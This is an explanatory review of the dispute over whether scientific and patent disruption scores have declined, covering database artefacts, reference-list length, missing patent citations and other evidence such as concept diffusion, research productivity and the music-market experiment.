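On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a critique of Park and colleagues' study alongside a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). The critics argue that incomplete database records account for much of the reported decline. Other researchers say that longer reference lists automatically lower disruption scores, that the patent data are missing many citations, or that high scores often have little to do with breakthroughs. These objections need to be addressed separately, because the decline could withstand one and not another.

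### Records with no references

A cited paper with no recorded references always scores 1, because its "both" and "references only" groups are empty:

CD = (paper only − 0) ÷ (paper only + 0 + 0) = 1

An obituary with one citation therefore scores higher than Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, which scored 0.62. A paper that nobody cites has no score, because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

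Because most other papers score close to zero, a small share of such records can dominate an average. Suppose that zero-reference records make up 30 per cent of a field's cited papers in one year and 3 per cent some decades later, while all the other papers average 0.02 throughout. The field's average in the two years is

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314

0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.049

The average falls by 84 per cent, although the ordinary papers have not changed.

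In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that something similar happened in the 2023 study. They found that 972,161 of its papers (4.3 per cent) and 142,362 of its patents (4.9 per cent) scored exactly 1. The study's averages included these records, but a bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the histograms. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

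To find out why so many records scored 1, Holst and colleagues examined the public patent data and SciSciNet, which has nearly 40 million papers from the period. Among the records that scored 1, 97 per cent of the papers and 78 per cent of the patents listed no references. These records' share of the total shrank over time. Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. They concluded that the falling averages mostly reflected better record-keeping.

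Park and colleagues had adjusted for the number of references in their regressions, but they assumed that each additional reference changes the score by the same amount. That assumption fails at zero references, where the score jumps to 1. Holst and colleagues therefore added a variable for whether a record has any references. This raised the share of variation in scores that the regression explained from 15 to 95 per cent for papers in SciSciNet and from 10 to 52 per cent for patents.

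### How much of the decline remains

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), an earlier version of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk applied the critics' regression to their own data and still found a decline. The table compares the two groups' estimates of how far the predicted score fell between the first and last years.

| Analysis | Data | Original regression | With the variable for zero references |
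|---|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues, papers | SciSciNet, 1944–2011 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Park and colleagues, papers | Web of Science, 1945–2010 | | 0.082 |
| Holst and colleagues, patents | Patents View, 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Park and colleagues, patents | Patents View, 1980–2010 | | 0.155 |

For patents, the groups used the same data and their estimates are almost identical, with about two-fifths of the decline remaining. For papers, about a quarter remains in SciSciNet. In Web of Science, the remaining 0.082 is roughly a fifth of the fall in the 2023 paper's raw averages, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The Web of Science comparison is rough because the raw averages lack the regression's other adjustments.

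The two sides describe these numbers differently. Vincent Ginis, the project's leader, said in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Holst's university, that "almost the entire decline" disappears after the correction. The critique's title is more cautious in *Nature* than in the preprint, with "can partially drive" replacing "hidden drivers". INSEAD, the business school where Park works, calls the remaining decline large and statistically significant.

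Park and colleagues criticise Holst's group for judging the corrected trend by eye when the group's own regression showed a statistically significant decline. The criticism is fair, but with more than 22 million papers even a tiny change would be statistically significant. The size of the change matters more, and it can look small or large depending on the scale. A paper's score falls by 0.08 if just four out of every hundred later works move from "paper only" to "both". But scores are so tightly packed that adding 0.082 to the median paper's score would lift it to the 93rd percentile.

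Park and colleagues emphasise the second scale. They ranked the papers in SciSciNet by disruption, leaving out those without references, and found that the average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. By the same kind of measure, the proportion of women in research teams rose by 13.6 points and team size by 28. But publication year accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in disruption ranks, so papers from the same year differed from one another far more than the yearly averages did.

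They also compare the remaining decline in papers' scores with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the average is so low. If 4.3 per cent of papers score exactly 1, they alone add 0.043 to the average, so the other papers average slightly less than zero, assuming that both figures cover the same sample.

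### Whether the critics' data are reliable

Much of Park and colleagues' reply concerns the quality of SciSciNet, where the share of records with no references is nearly three times that in Web of Science. Holst and colleagues included all fields and document types, whereas Park and colleagues used only research articles and excluded the humanities, where almost 70 per cent of SciSciNet's records list no references. According to INSEAD, one in five works in Holst and colleagues' sample was not research; these included editorials, book reviews and children's books. Such works often have no references, so a record that lists none is not necessarily a database error.

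Park and colleagues also looked up the critics' sample of 100 papers in Web of Science. The database contained 48 of them and had properly recorded the references of 45. The 2023 study had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was not a research article. Other studies also report fewer missing references in Web of Science. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), 10.2 per cent of Web of Science papers have no references, while the share in the study's main dataset ranges from 37.1 per cent in materials science to 79.3 per cent in the arts.

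These are good reasons to distrust estimates from SciSciNet, but they don't explain why removing the papers that score 1 from Park and colleagues' own sample nearly eliminates the decline. Park and colleagues object that this removes too much, since a paper with references also scores 1 if every later work cites it and none of those references. Such papers are rare in SciSciNet, but their share in Web of Science may differ. A more direct check would be to draw a random sample of zero-reference records from Web of Science and open the original documents.

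Park and colleagues say they deliberately included works with no references because the most original inventions may have no predecessors to cite. They list several early biotechnology patents that cite no earlier patents, including Milstein and Köhler's on monoclonal antibodies. Excluding all such patents could therefore discard important inventions. However, these patents' score of 1 is not evidence that they were disruptive, since a trivial patent without references gets the same score after one citation. One could report these patents separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

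The dispute has continued since August. Holst told The Economist that his group had reconstructed the Web of Science sample and that their critique held. Russell Funk, Park's co-author, replied that the group had reconstructed it improperly. Holst and colleagues have posted a further reply on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What the shuffled networks show

The two groups also disagree about the simulations in which Park and colleagues shuffled citations at random. The 2023 paper reported that real papers were less disruptive than shuffled ones and that the gap, measured in standard deviations, grew over time. Holst and colleagues plotted the average scores and found that those of the shuffled networks declined almost exactly as the real ones did, while the gap between the averages narrowed. The gap in standard deviations had grown because the shuffled scores came to vary less.

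Shuffling the citations leaves each paper with the same number of references, so papers with none still get a disruption score of 1. Holst and colleagues take the matching decline in the shuffled network as proof that these papers drive the trend. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling also preserves other features, including roughly how many later works cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. The matching decline shows that the network's structure can produce a falling average, but it doesn't show that the papers with no references are the cause.

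Park and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a version of the index that leaves out the "references only" group. The real average declined, while the shuffled average stayed flat at almost 1. This result is weak evidence. A citation moved to a random paper in a huge database will hardly ever land on one of the original paper's references, so the shuffled score would be close to 1 in any year, whatever happened to reference lists. In real literature, papers on the same subject draw on the same sources, so longer lists can create many more overlaps than they do in the shuffled data.

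In their other new test, which is more informative, they added each paper's shuffled score to the critics' regression, and disruption scores still declined for both papers and patents. The test no longer depends on shrinking standard deviations, but it still cannot account for overlaps between papers on the same subject.

### Longer reference lists

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that disruption scores fall as the literature grows and reference lists lengthen. A paper's score moves closer to zero when more later works cite its references but not the paper itself. When later works that would have cited only the paper also cite one of its references, a positive score can turn negative. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* reports that the average score changes sign at about 11 or 12 references.

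The table illustrates both effects with invented numbers. It assumes that 80 later works cite a paper, each with a 6 per cent chance of also citing any given one of the paper's references. Each reference adds 40 works that cite it but not the paper. With n references, the expected number of works in the "paper only" group is 80 × 0.94ⁿ.

| References in the paper | Paper only | Both | References only | Score |
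|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 21 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 43 | 37 | 400 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 23 | 57 | 800 | −0.04 |
| 40 | 7 | 73 | 1,600 | −0.04 |
| 80 | 1 | 79 | 3,200 | −0.02 |

The score falls steeply at first and then levels off near zero, even though later authors treat every reference the same way throughout. This is the general shape of the trend that Park and colleagues reported. The drop from 0.13 to −0.04 is larger than the decline of 0.082 that remains after the correction for zero-reference records. The numbers are invented, so they show only that longer reference lists could have caused the remaining decline.

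Park and colleagues' adjustment for the length of reference lists cannot rule this out, because their regression fits a straight line, while the relationship in the table is a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. Going from 5 references to 10 lowers the score by 0.12, but going from 20 to 40 hardly changes it. Holst and colleagues mention that using the logarithm of the number of references might improve the adjustment.

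Other versions of the index solve only part of the problem. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) uses one that leaves out the "references only" group, so a paper with 30 works in the "paper only" group and 50 in the "both" group would score −0.25 no matter how many others cited only its references. Longer reference lists would still put more papers in the "both" group. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) leaves out papers without references and ranks each paper only against others from the same year. That makes comparisons within a year fairer, but it removes any long-term trend along with the bias.

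In their reply, Park and colleagues report declines in four alternative measures, all calculated after excluding papers with no references. One measure counts a later work in the "both" group only if it cites several of the paper's references. In Web of Science, the average rank on this measure fell by 23 percentile points. Requiring several shared references should filter out some accidental overlaps, but the requirement is easier to meet when a paper has more references. A stricter test would compare papers from different decades that have equally long reference lists and whose references have been cited a similar number of times.

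### Petersen and colleagues' corrected trend

Petersen and colleagues reanalysed 7.8 million SciSciNet papers from 1995 to 2015 and concluded that the trends left after their adjustments were "at the level of noise". According to The Economist, they also claimed that disruption may have increased between 2005 and 2015.

Park and colleagues respond in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of the literature that they wrote with two others. They point out that the analysis begins after the steepest part of the decline and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references or more than a thousand citations, which may remove many disruptive ones.

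Both criticisms limit the result. The papers that tend to score above zero are those with fewer than ten references, so excluding them removes much of the work that would count as disruptive on the index. The exclusion also helps by removing every zero-reference record. Petersen and colleagues' analysis therefore addresses both problems at once, though only for two decades.

The choice of period matters even more. In Park and colleagues' own regression with the critics' variable, papers' scores had fallen by 0.051 by 1980, 0.064 by 1995 and 0.082 by 2010. Only 0.018 of that decline came after 1995, so the two groups disagree less about recent papers than their conclusions suggest. Nearly two-thirds of the total decline came before 1980, when the databases recorded fewer references. Testing the whole period would require applying Petersen and colleagues' adjustments to papers from those earlier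 decades as well.

### Consequences for large fields

In Chu and Evans's data, the share of papers with positive disruption scores fell from 49 per cent in small fields to 13 per cent in the largest. Longer reference lists could explain part of this fall if they were more common in the years when fields were large.

Disruption scores fall over time as well as with field size. Wu and colleagues' inventory includes a study of 41 million papers in which the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020. Since fields grew over that period, Chu and Evans's result may largely reflect this trend. They could separate the effect of field size from the trend by comparing fields of different sizes in the same year, using only papers with equally long reference lists.

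Zero-reference records probably had less influence on Chu and Evans's result, because their scores, which came from the study of team size by Wu, Wang and Evans, seem to contain few such records. In Park and colleagues' data, 4.3 per cent of papers scored exactly 1. If the same were true of Chu and Evans's data, those papers would nearly fill the top 5 per cent, leaving implausibly few ordinary papers above its threshold of just 0.0256.

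The dispute doesn't affect Chu and Evans's finding that the most-cited papers keep their ranks for longer in large fields, because that analysis doesn't use the disruption index. But it weakens the inference from a stable canon to slower progress, because their direct evidence that new papers in large fields are less disruptive may partly reflect how many references authors include.

### Missing patent citations

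Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) raised a related objection to the patent results in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*. They found that Park and colleagues' data were missing many citations near the beginning and end of the period, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), the preprint of Petersen and colleagues' paper.

Missing citations near the start of a database's coverage can make old patents look disruptive. Suppose a patent from 1980 cites ten earlier patents, but the database has only the two most recent. If a later patent that cites the 1980 patent has a 6 per cent chance of also citing each earlier one, as in the table above, about 46 per cent of these later patents would cite at least one of the ten. Only about 12 per cent would cite one of the two on record, so most of the overlaps would be missing from the data. More of the references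 in a patent from 2000 would probably be recent enough to appear in the database. Average scores would then fall as the records became more complete.

Near the end of the period, some of the missing citations are those that patents would have received from later patents. Their absence can raise or lower scores, depending on which group loses the most works.

After restoring the missing citations, Macher and colleagues found that disruption had increased in several technologies central to computing and information. The inventory describes the result as a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology. It counts the rebound among several exceptions to the general decline, and argues that a measurement error would not produce such structured differences between fields. But a measurement error can also produce structured differences, because a technology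 whose inventors mostly cite recent patents would lose fewer references than one whose inventors cite old ones.

Incomplete reference lists also limit what the critics' regression can show. Their additional variable identifies patents with no recorded references, but it misses patents with only some of their references recorded, such as two out of ten. Part of the remaining decline of about 0.16 in patents could therefore come from incomplete lists. Running the regression on Macher and colleagues' more complete data would test this.

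### Whether a high score means a breakthrough

Even with perfect records, a high score shows only that later authors cited a paper without its references, and they may have had many reasons for doing so. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post on the debate, describes a paper in *Research Policy* by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, which lists several:

- The paper gives an old idea a new name, so readers do not connect it with earlier work.
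- Later authors mention a famous paper for prestige and do not engage with its subject.
- The paper omits earlier work that it should have cited.
- The paper is a review that summarises its field so well that people cite it instead of the original studies.

A good review preserves earlier findings by making them easier to use, yet it can have the same disruption score as a paper that proved earlier work wrong.

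Newig and colleagues think the index is particularly misleading in the social sciences, which had the highest average scores of the four groups of fields in the 2023 study. Park and colleagues would read those scores as a sign that social scientists break with earlier research more often, but Newig and colleagues attribute them to fragmentation. Where researchers share few theories or methods, later authors may cite a paper but not the work it cites because they belong to a different school, even if the paper has not replaced that work.

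According to the blog post, Christian Leibel and Lutz Bornmann point out in their literature review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, that social scientists often cite books, which databases such as Web of Science do not index. The disruption index misses those references, so a paper that builds on a well-known book can appear to build on nothing. They also warn that scores depend on how many references a paper has and how often other people cite those references.

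The *Research Policy* paper is conceptual and contains no new citation analysis. Its main empirical illustration is a search for the phrase "fresh look", which appeared in more than 4,900 papers. Social science papers made up 27 per cent of these, but only 8 per cent of the database. This fits the view that social scientists often repackage existing ideas, but some papers that use the phrase may take a new approach.

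These objections apply more to what the scores mean than to why they fell. Misleadingly high scores could have produced a downward trend only if they became less common. That may have happened if databases began to index more books or if social scientists began to draw on more of the same literature. In the second case, falling scores would be a sign of progress, since researchers would be building on one another's work.

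The blog post also describes a survey of 761 major breakthroughs, which found that virtually all of them developed cumulatively. If so, science could produce more breakthroughs while its average disruption score fell. Results that overturn earlier ones still matter, for example when a failed replication shows that researchers have relied on a false finding. But the index does not distinguish such results from reviews and relabelled ideas.

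### More than a hundred other studies

Park and colleagues' broadest answer is that many other researchers have found the same decline. The inventory lists 105 studies of trends in disruption, most of which report a decline. The studies cover subjects as different as physics, surgery, music and mobile phones. Several do not use citations, so gaps in reference lists cannot explain their results, though these studies have other measurement problems.

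The number of studies that do use citations is less persuasive, because many take their data from SciSciNet, OpenAlex or Microsoft's discontinued catalogue, from which SciSciNet derives. If these databases are as incomplete as Park and colleagues say in criticising Holst's analysis, repeating the calculation with them only weakly supports the decline. Studies that exclude zero-reference papers are more useful, but longer reference lists can still affect their results.

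The inventory also started from papers that cite four influential studies of disruption, including Park and colleagues' own. Its authors acknowledge that this may miss relevant work, but they included studies that reported trends only in passing, which should reduce the bias towards striking results. They also found exceptions, including studies that report rising disruption in artificial intelligence research after 2014 and in foetal surgery.

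Some studies listed in the inventory as showing a decline report only that the number of disruptive papers grew more slowly than the literature as a whole. In the study of 41 million papers, for example, the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable. Researchers can therefore agree that the share of disruptive papers fell without agreeing that science produces fewer breakthroughs.

### What is settled

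Some of the dispute is now more about emphasis than facts. Cited records with no references always score 1 on the disruption index, and they account for a large part of the fall in the averages that Park and colleagues published in 2023. A smaller decline remains in both groups' regressions, and it is too large to be sampling error, especially for patents.

The cause of this remaining decline is still unclear. Researchers may depend more on earlier work than they used to, or longer reference lists and incomplete records may only make it look that way. Telling these explanations apart requires complete reference lists for a sample of papers from every decade and for the later works that cite them. Learning whether lower scores meant fewer important discoveries would also require reading some of the papers or asking experts about them.

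### Closed data and the use of the finding in policy

The dispute might have ended sooner if both sides had been able to use the same data. Web of Science's terms prevented Park and colleagues from sharing all of theirs. In *Disruption eruption* (2026), Stephen Curry and Ludo Waltman of the Research on Research Institute argue that this forced the critics to use a different database and left each side attacking the other's data. They take no position on who is right. Waltman's research centre at Leiden University has decided to stop using Web of Science, partly because other researchers cannot reproduce studies that depend on it.

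Curry and Waltman also criticise *Nature* for taking three years to publish the exchange. Holst's group submitted its critique in 2023. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, *Nature* ran an editorial and a news article about the original study while the critique was under review, and the journal's rules prevented the critics from speaking to the press. The preprint had been public since 2024, so specialists could read the objections, but most people who saw the original headlines probably never heard of them.

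Meanwhile, the 2023 finding had reached policymakers. It came up in US congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials, and it informed innovation policy in Flanders. Curry and Waltman report that the Trump administration also cited the study in "Science – A New Golden Age", a policy paper on restructuring American research funding.

The finding is weak support for such a far-reaching change in how governments fund research. The reported falls of around 90 per cent shrink greatly when missing references are accounted for, and the 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant. It also did not test whether a different funding system would produce more of them. There may be good reasons for the change, but supporting it would take evidence about the effects of funding, which a trend in the disruption index cannot provide.

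## Evidence from wording, spread of concepts and research productivity

Scientists' citation habits can change while their discoveries stay the same. The reported slowdown would therefore be more convincing if it also appeared in evidence other than citations, such as the wording of papers, the effort required for technical progress and scientists' opinions of past discoveries.

### Words in titles and abstracts

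Park and colleagues looked for signs of declining disruption in the wording of the same papers and patents. They reasoned that a disruptive discovery often needs new words, or new combinations of old ones, to describe it. After removing numbers and common words such as "the", they calculated two measures for each field and year:

- *Diversity*: the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
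- *New combinations*: the share of word pairs in titles that had not appeared together in an earlier title in that field.

Both measures fell for papers and patents. But diversity falls automatically as the amount of text grows, as Milojević (2015) warned in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*. The table shows why, using a hypothetical case in which authors always pick words at random from the same 10,000 equally common words.

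| Words in a year's titles | Different words, on average | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | almost 10,000 | 0.10 |

Real vocabularies are uneven and keep growing, so the exact figures would differ, but more text would still lower the ratio. Park and colleagues used all of a field's titles from a given year, so rising output alone would have reduced their measure. They found similar results with normalized entropy, which measures how evenly authors use different words, but that measure can also change with the amount of text. The share of new combinations has a related problem, because a pair can be new only once and the list of used pairs grows every year.

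Park and colleagues also compared the most common verbs in titles. In the early decades these included "produce", "form", "determine" and "measure". By 2010, verbs such as "improve", "enhance", "use" and "associate" had almost completely replaced them. Park and colleagues see this as a shift from making discoveries to improving and applying existing knowledge.

The amount of text matters much less for this comparison, but the verbs can be interpreted in other ways. Measurement can be routine work, and Milojević treated "measurement" and "determination" as general words that do not identify a scientific concept. The mix of fields may also have changed. "Prepare" is typical of chemistry and "associate" of biomedicine, where a paper announcing a newly discovered gene may describe it as "associated with" a disease. Repeating the comparison within each field would show how much of the shift remains.

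### The range of concepts

Milojević compared samples of equal size to avoid the problem of growing text. She split titles into phrases at punctuation marks and general words, kept at most the last three words of each phrase, and counted the different phrases in every 10,000, which is about the number of phrases in 3,000 articles' titles. Clancy illustrates the method with the most-cited paper in science, "Protein measurement with the Folin phenol reagent", which yields the phrases "protein measurement" and "Folin phenol reagent".

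Milojević applied the method to about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Over periods of 60 to 130 years, the number of articles published each year grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but the number of different phrases per sample grew only a few-fold. In physics, the range of phrases expanded quickly from the late 1950s and more slowly from the mid-1980s. In astronomy, it was still expanding at about the same pace when the data ended in 2010.

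These results cast doubt on the falling diversity that Park and colleagues reported because, with the amount of text held constant, the variety of phrases rose over much of the same period. They are weaker evidence that the number of ideas has grown far more slowly than the number of papers. A sample of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 different ones, so a field that began with 3,000 could at most slightly more than triple its score, however many new ideas its researchers had. Larger samples gave similar trends, which suggests that this limit did not distort the timing of the changes much. But the number of papers has no such limit, so its growth rate is not comparable with that of phrase variety.

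The method can also miss major advances. The range of phrases in physics hardly changed in the early twentieth century, when physicists were developing relativity and quantum mechanics. Milojević attributes this to her data, which cover only American journals, while most of the founders of modern physics published in Europe.

According to Clancy, Milojević updated the analysis in 2022 for science as a whole and found that the range of phrases rose through much of the twentieth century, but that since the 1970s the rise gradually stopped and then reversed slightly. This is the best evidence from wording of a slowdown, because the samples were again of equal size. Clancy also cites a study by Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis, which found that the number of different keywords grew more slowly than the number of papers between 1999 and 2013. That is less informative, because keywords repeat more often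 as papers accumulate, even if researchers' interests stay equally varied.

Larger teams may explain part of the slowdown. In Milojević's data, physics and astronomy papers by teams of ten covered about 85 per cent as many concepts as an equal-sized sample by single authors or small teams. Physics papers with more than a hundred authors covered only 35 per cent as many. As teams grow, an average sample of papers could therefore cover fewer concepts even if the field publishes no more papers than before.

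### How far new concepts travel

A field can keep producing new concepts that few people outside it adopt. The economists Enrico Berkes and Ruben Gaetani examined this possibility in a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) followed more than 42,000 concepts through PubMed, a database of biomedical literature:

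1. They looked for terms from a medical thesaurus that first appeared in abstracts between 1980 and 2009, such as "leptin" and "exome sequencing", and kept those that at least three later papers used.
2. For each concept, they identified the papers that used it within a year of its first appearance and those that adopted it within ten years.
3. They used a language model to represent each abstract as a list of numbers, so that they could calculate how far apart two abstracts were in meaning.
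4. They took the median distance between the early papers and the adopters as the concept's breadth of diffusion.

For example, a 1996 paper on immunity in fruit flies was at a distance of 0.33 from another paper on fruit-fly immunity, 0.58 from one on immunity in mammals and 0.74 from one in an unrelated area of biomedicine.

The median distance was about 0.06 lower for concepts introduced in 2009 than for those introduced in 1980, a fall of roughly half a standard deviation. This is about a quarter of the difference between the fruit-fly and mammal examples, so concepts still spread, but less far. The fall does not seem to come from biomedical abstracts becoming more alike, because the distances rose slightly over time when Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject areas.

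The number of new concepts varied between about 1,000 and 1,700 a year, with no clear trend. Because the number of biomedical papers was growing, the average number of new concepts per paper fell. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while total output grew.

Berkes and Gaetani attribute the narrower diffusion to increasingly technical language. As knowledge accumulates, researchers specialise, and they lose more precision when they explain their ideas in plain words. Plain language helps outsiders, but recognition and promotion depend mainly on colleagues in the same field. Between 1980 and 2009, researchers who introduced new concepts became more specialised, and the share of common words in their abstracts fell by about four percentage points.

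Concepts introduced in plainer language also spread further. That could be because they were more widely useful, so Berkes and Gaetani compared how each concept spread across fields. More papers adopted a concept in fields where the words in its early abstracts were already common. This is better evidence that language matters, since the concept is the same in each field.

But language and specialisation explain only a small part of the decline. Multiplying the changes in both by Berkes and Gaetani's regression coefficients gives a fall of 0.008 to 0.013, or about an eighth to a fifth of the total. Better measures might raise that share. The growth of specialities may also have contributed, because a concept in a large speciality can have more of its users nearby. Berkes and Gaetani did not test whether concepts from larger fields spread less far.

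Their sample also covers only the health and life sciences, so it misses some of the most important transfers of ideas between fields. They give the example of X-ray crystallography, which began in physics and later helped reveal the structure of DNA. And because they use the median distance, a few valuable uses in a distant field would barely raise a concept's score.

### Research effort per unit of progress

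Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to sustain a given rate of technical progress. They define research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers, which is roughly how many such workers the money could have hired.

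Their best-known case is semiconductors. Since 1971, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 35 per cent a year. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, productivity fell from

35 ÷ 1 = 35 in 1971

to

35 ÷ 18 = 1.9 in 2014

That is an average decline of 6.8 per cent a year. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

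The size of the decline in semiconductor research productivity depends on which spending is counted. Most of the alternatives give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since Intel was tiny in 1971. Missing data on early research spending would also exaggerate the decline, just as missing references in old papers exaggerate the fall in disruption. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including early companies that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild.

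Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, in which case doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues consider an alternative in which output depends on research effort raised to the power of 3/4. An 18-fold increase in effort would then count as about a ninefold increase, and productivity would fall by a factor of about nine.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection by asking why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Relative to research effort, the industry added over 160,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

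### Harder problems or misplaced attention

Falling productivity could mean that the remaining problems are harder or that too many researchers are working on unpromising ones. The table compares the two possibilities using invented numbers.

| | Early period | Later, if problems are harder | Later, if attention is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Researchers on promising problems | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
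| Years of their work per advance | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Advances a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Advances per researcher | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Productivity falls tenfold in both cases, but the remedies differ. If attention is misplaced, moving some of the other 900 researchers to promising problems would produce more advances. If the problems are harder, everyone is already working on promising ones, and faster progress would require more researchers or better tools. Telling the cases apart would require comparing what additional researchers achieve on neglected and popular problems.

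Harder problems explain the semiconductor case somewhat better than attention to established work does. Chip companies had a clear numerical target and customers who rewarded them for reaching it, so they had less reason than academics to keep returning to famous papers. Still, they may have stayed with one technical approach for too long.

Another explanation for the fall in research productivity is almost the opposite of crowding. Berkes and Gaetani describe a study in which Ganguli and colleagues found that inventions have become less similar to one another. Inventors may therefore learn less from each other's work, and Ganguli and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the fall to this.

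### Scientists' rankings of Nobel discoveries

For a survey described in *The Atlantic* in 2018, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. The physics survey included 93 physicists from leading departments, according to UnHerd. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how likely each decade's discoveries were to be chosen over those of other decades.

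Clancy reports that physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s most highly. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. Clancy argues that even a flat trend suggests science is getting harder, because the best discoveries should improve when the committees can choose from many more papers.

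The physicists' preference may partly reflect their education, since students learn quantum mechanics as the foundation of the subject. Its discoveries have also had longer to prove useful. Expert opinion is also an uncertain guide to importance. *Scientists Are Bad At Identifying Important Science, Study Finds*, in Popular Science, describes research in which experts in the same field disagreed about which studies mattered most and gave too much weight to the journal's prestige. Averaging many answers reduces the effect of individual disagreements, but it does not remove a bias that most physicists share.

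The comparison ends with the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Collison and Nielsen thought this scarcity was itself suggestive. Clancy found that papers less than twenty years old made up about 90 per cent of those behind each year's prizes before the 1970s, but close to 50 per cent by 2015. Recent work may be less impressive, but the committees may also have a backlog of older discoveries to honour while the discoverers are alive.

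### Which findings bear on entrenchment

None of these studies follows individual papers from year to year, so none tests entrenchment directly. Bloom and colleagues' results concern only the pace of progress, and they would be the same whether a field's most-cited papers changed every year or never. The Nobel survey also concerns progress, though physicists might admire the quantum era because their field's canon is entrenched.

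Berkes and Gaetani's findings are more relevant because a new concept that stays within its own speciality is unlikely to join the canon of a broad field. But Berkes and Gaetani attribute the decline mainly to readers' difficulty understanding new ideas, whereas Chu and Evans attribute entrenchment to a lack of time to consider them. Clearer writing would help more with the first problem than the second.

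A rough comparison of Milojević's results with field size gives mixed evidence. In physics, the range of concepts grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was level, which fits the idea that a large volume of papers holds back new ideas. But the rapid expansion had begun in the late 1950s, when the number of papers was rising quickly. Astronomy's output doubled every twelve years, faster than in physics or biomedicine, and its range of concepts kept expanding. But astronomy is still a fairly small field, so it may not have reached the size at which Chu and Evans would expect new ideas to be held back. A better test would apply Milojević's method to all 241 of Chu and Evans's subjects and compare how the range of concepts changed in large and small ones over the same years.

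## Experiments and natural experiments on who and what gets attention

Citation records can show that the most-cited papers keep their rank, but not why. To find out why, researchers need groups that differ in only one respect, such as whether people can see what others have chosen. They can create that difference in an experiment or look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some researchers and not others. The best-known such studies concern songs, lists of new papers, prizes, deaths, retirement and grants. None of them varied the size of a field, but they test mechanisms that growth might strengthen.

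### An artificial music market

In ordinary life each song or paper has only one history, so nobody can tell how it would have fared with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, published in 2006, gave the same songs several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Chance decided what each person saw:

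- *Independent group*: only the names of the bands and songs.
- *Social influence group*: the names, plus the number of times earlier participants had downloaded each song. This group was split at random into eight "worlds", and people saw only the downloads from their own world.

Every song began with no downloads in every world. A song's popularity in the independent group served as a measure of its quality, because participants there could not see what others had downloaded.

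Downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent group, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Success was also harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds, and these differences were larger between social worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

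In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the social influence group saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and inequality and unpredictability increased. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal. Some of the increase may have come from the popular songs' position on the page, since people tend to start at the top of a list.

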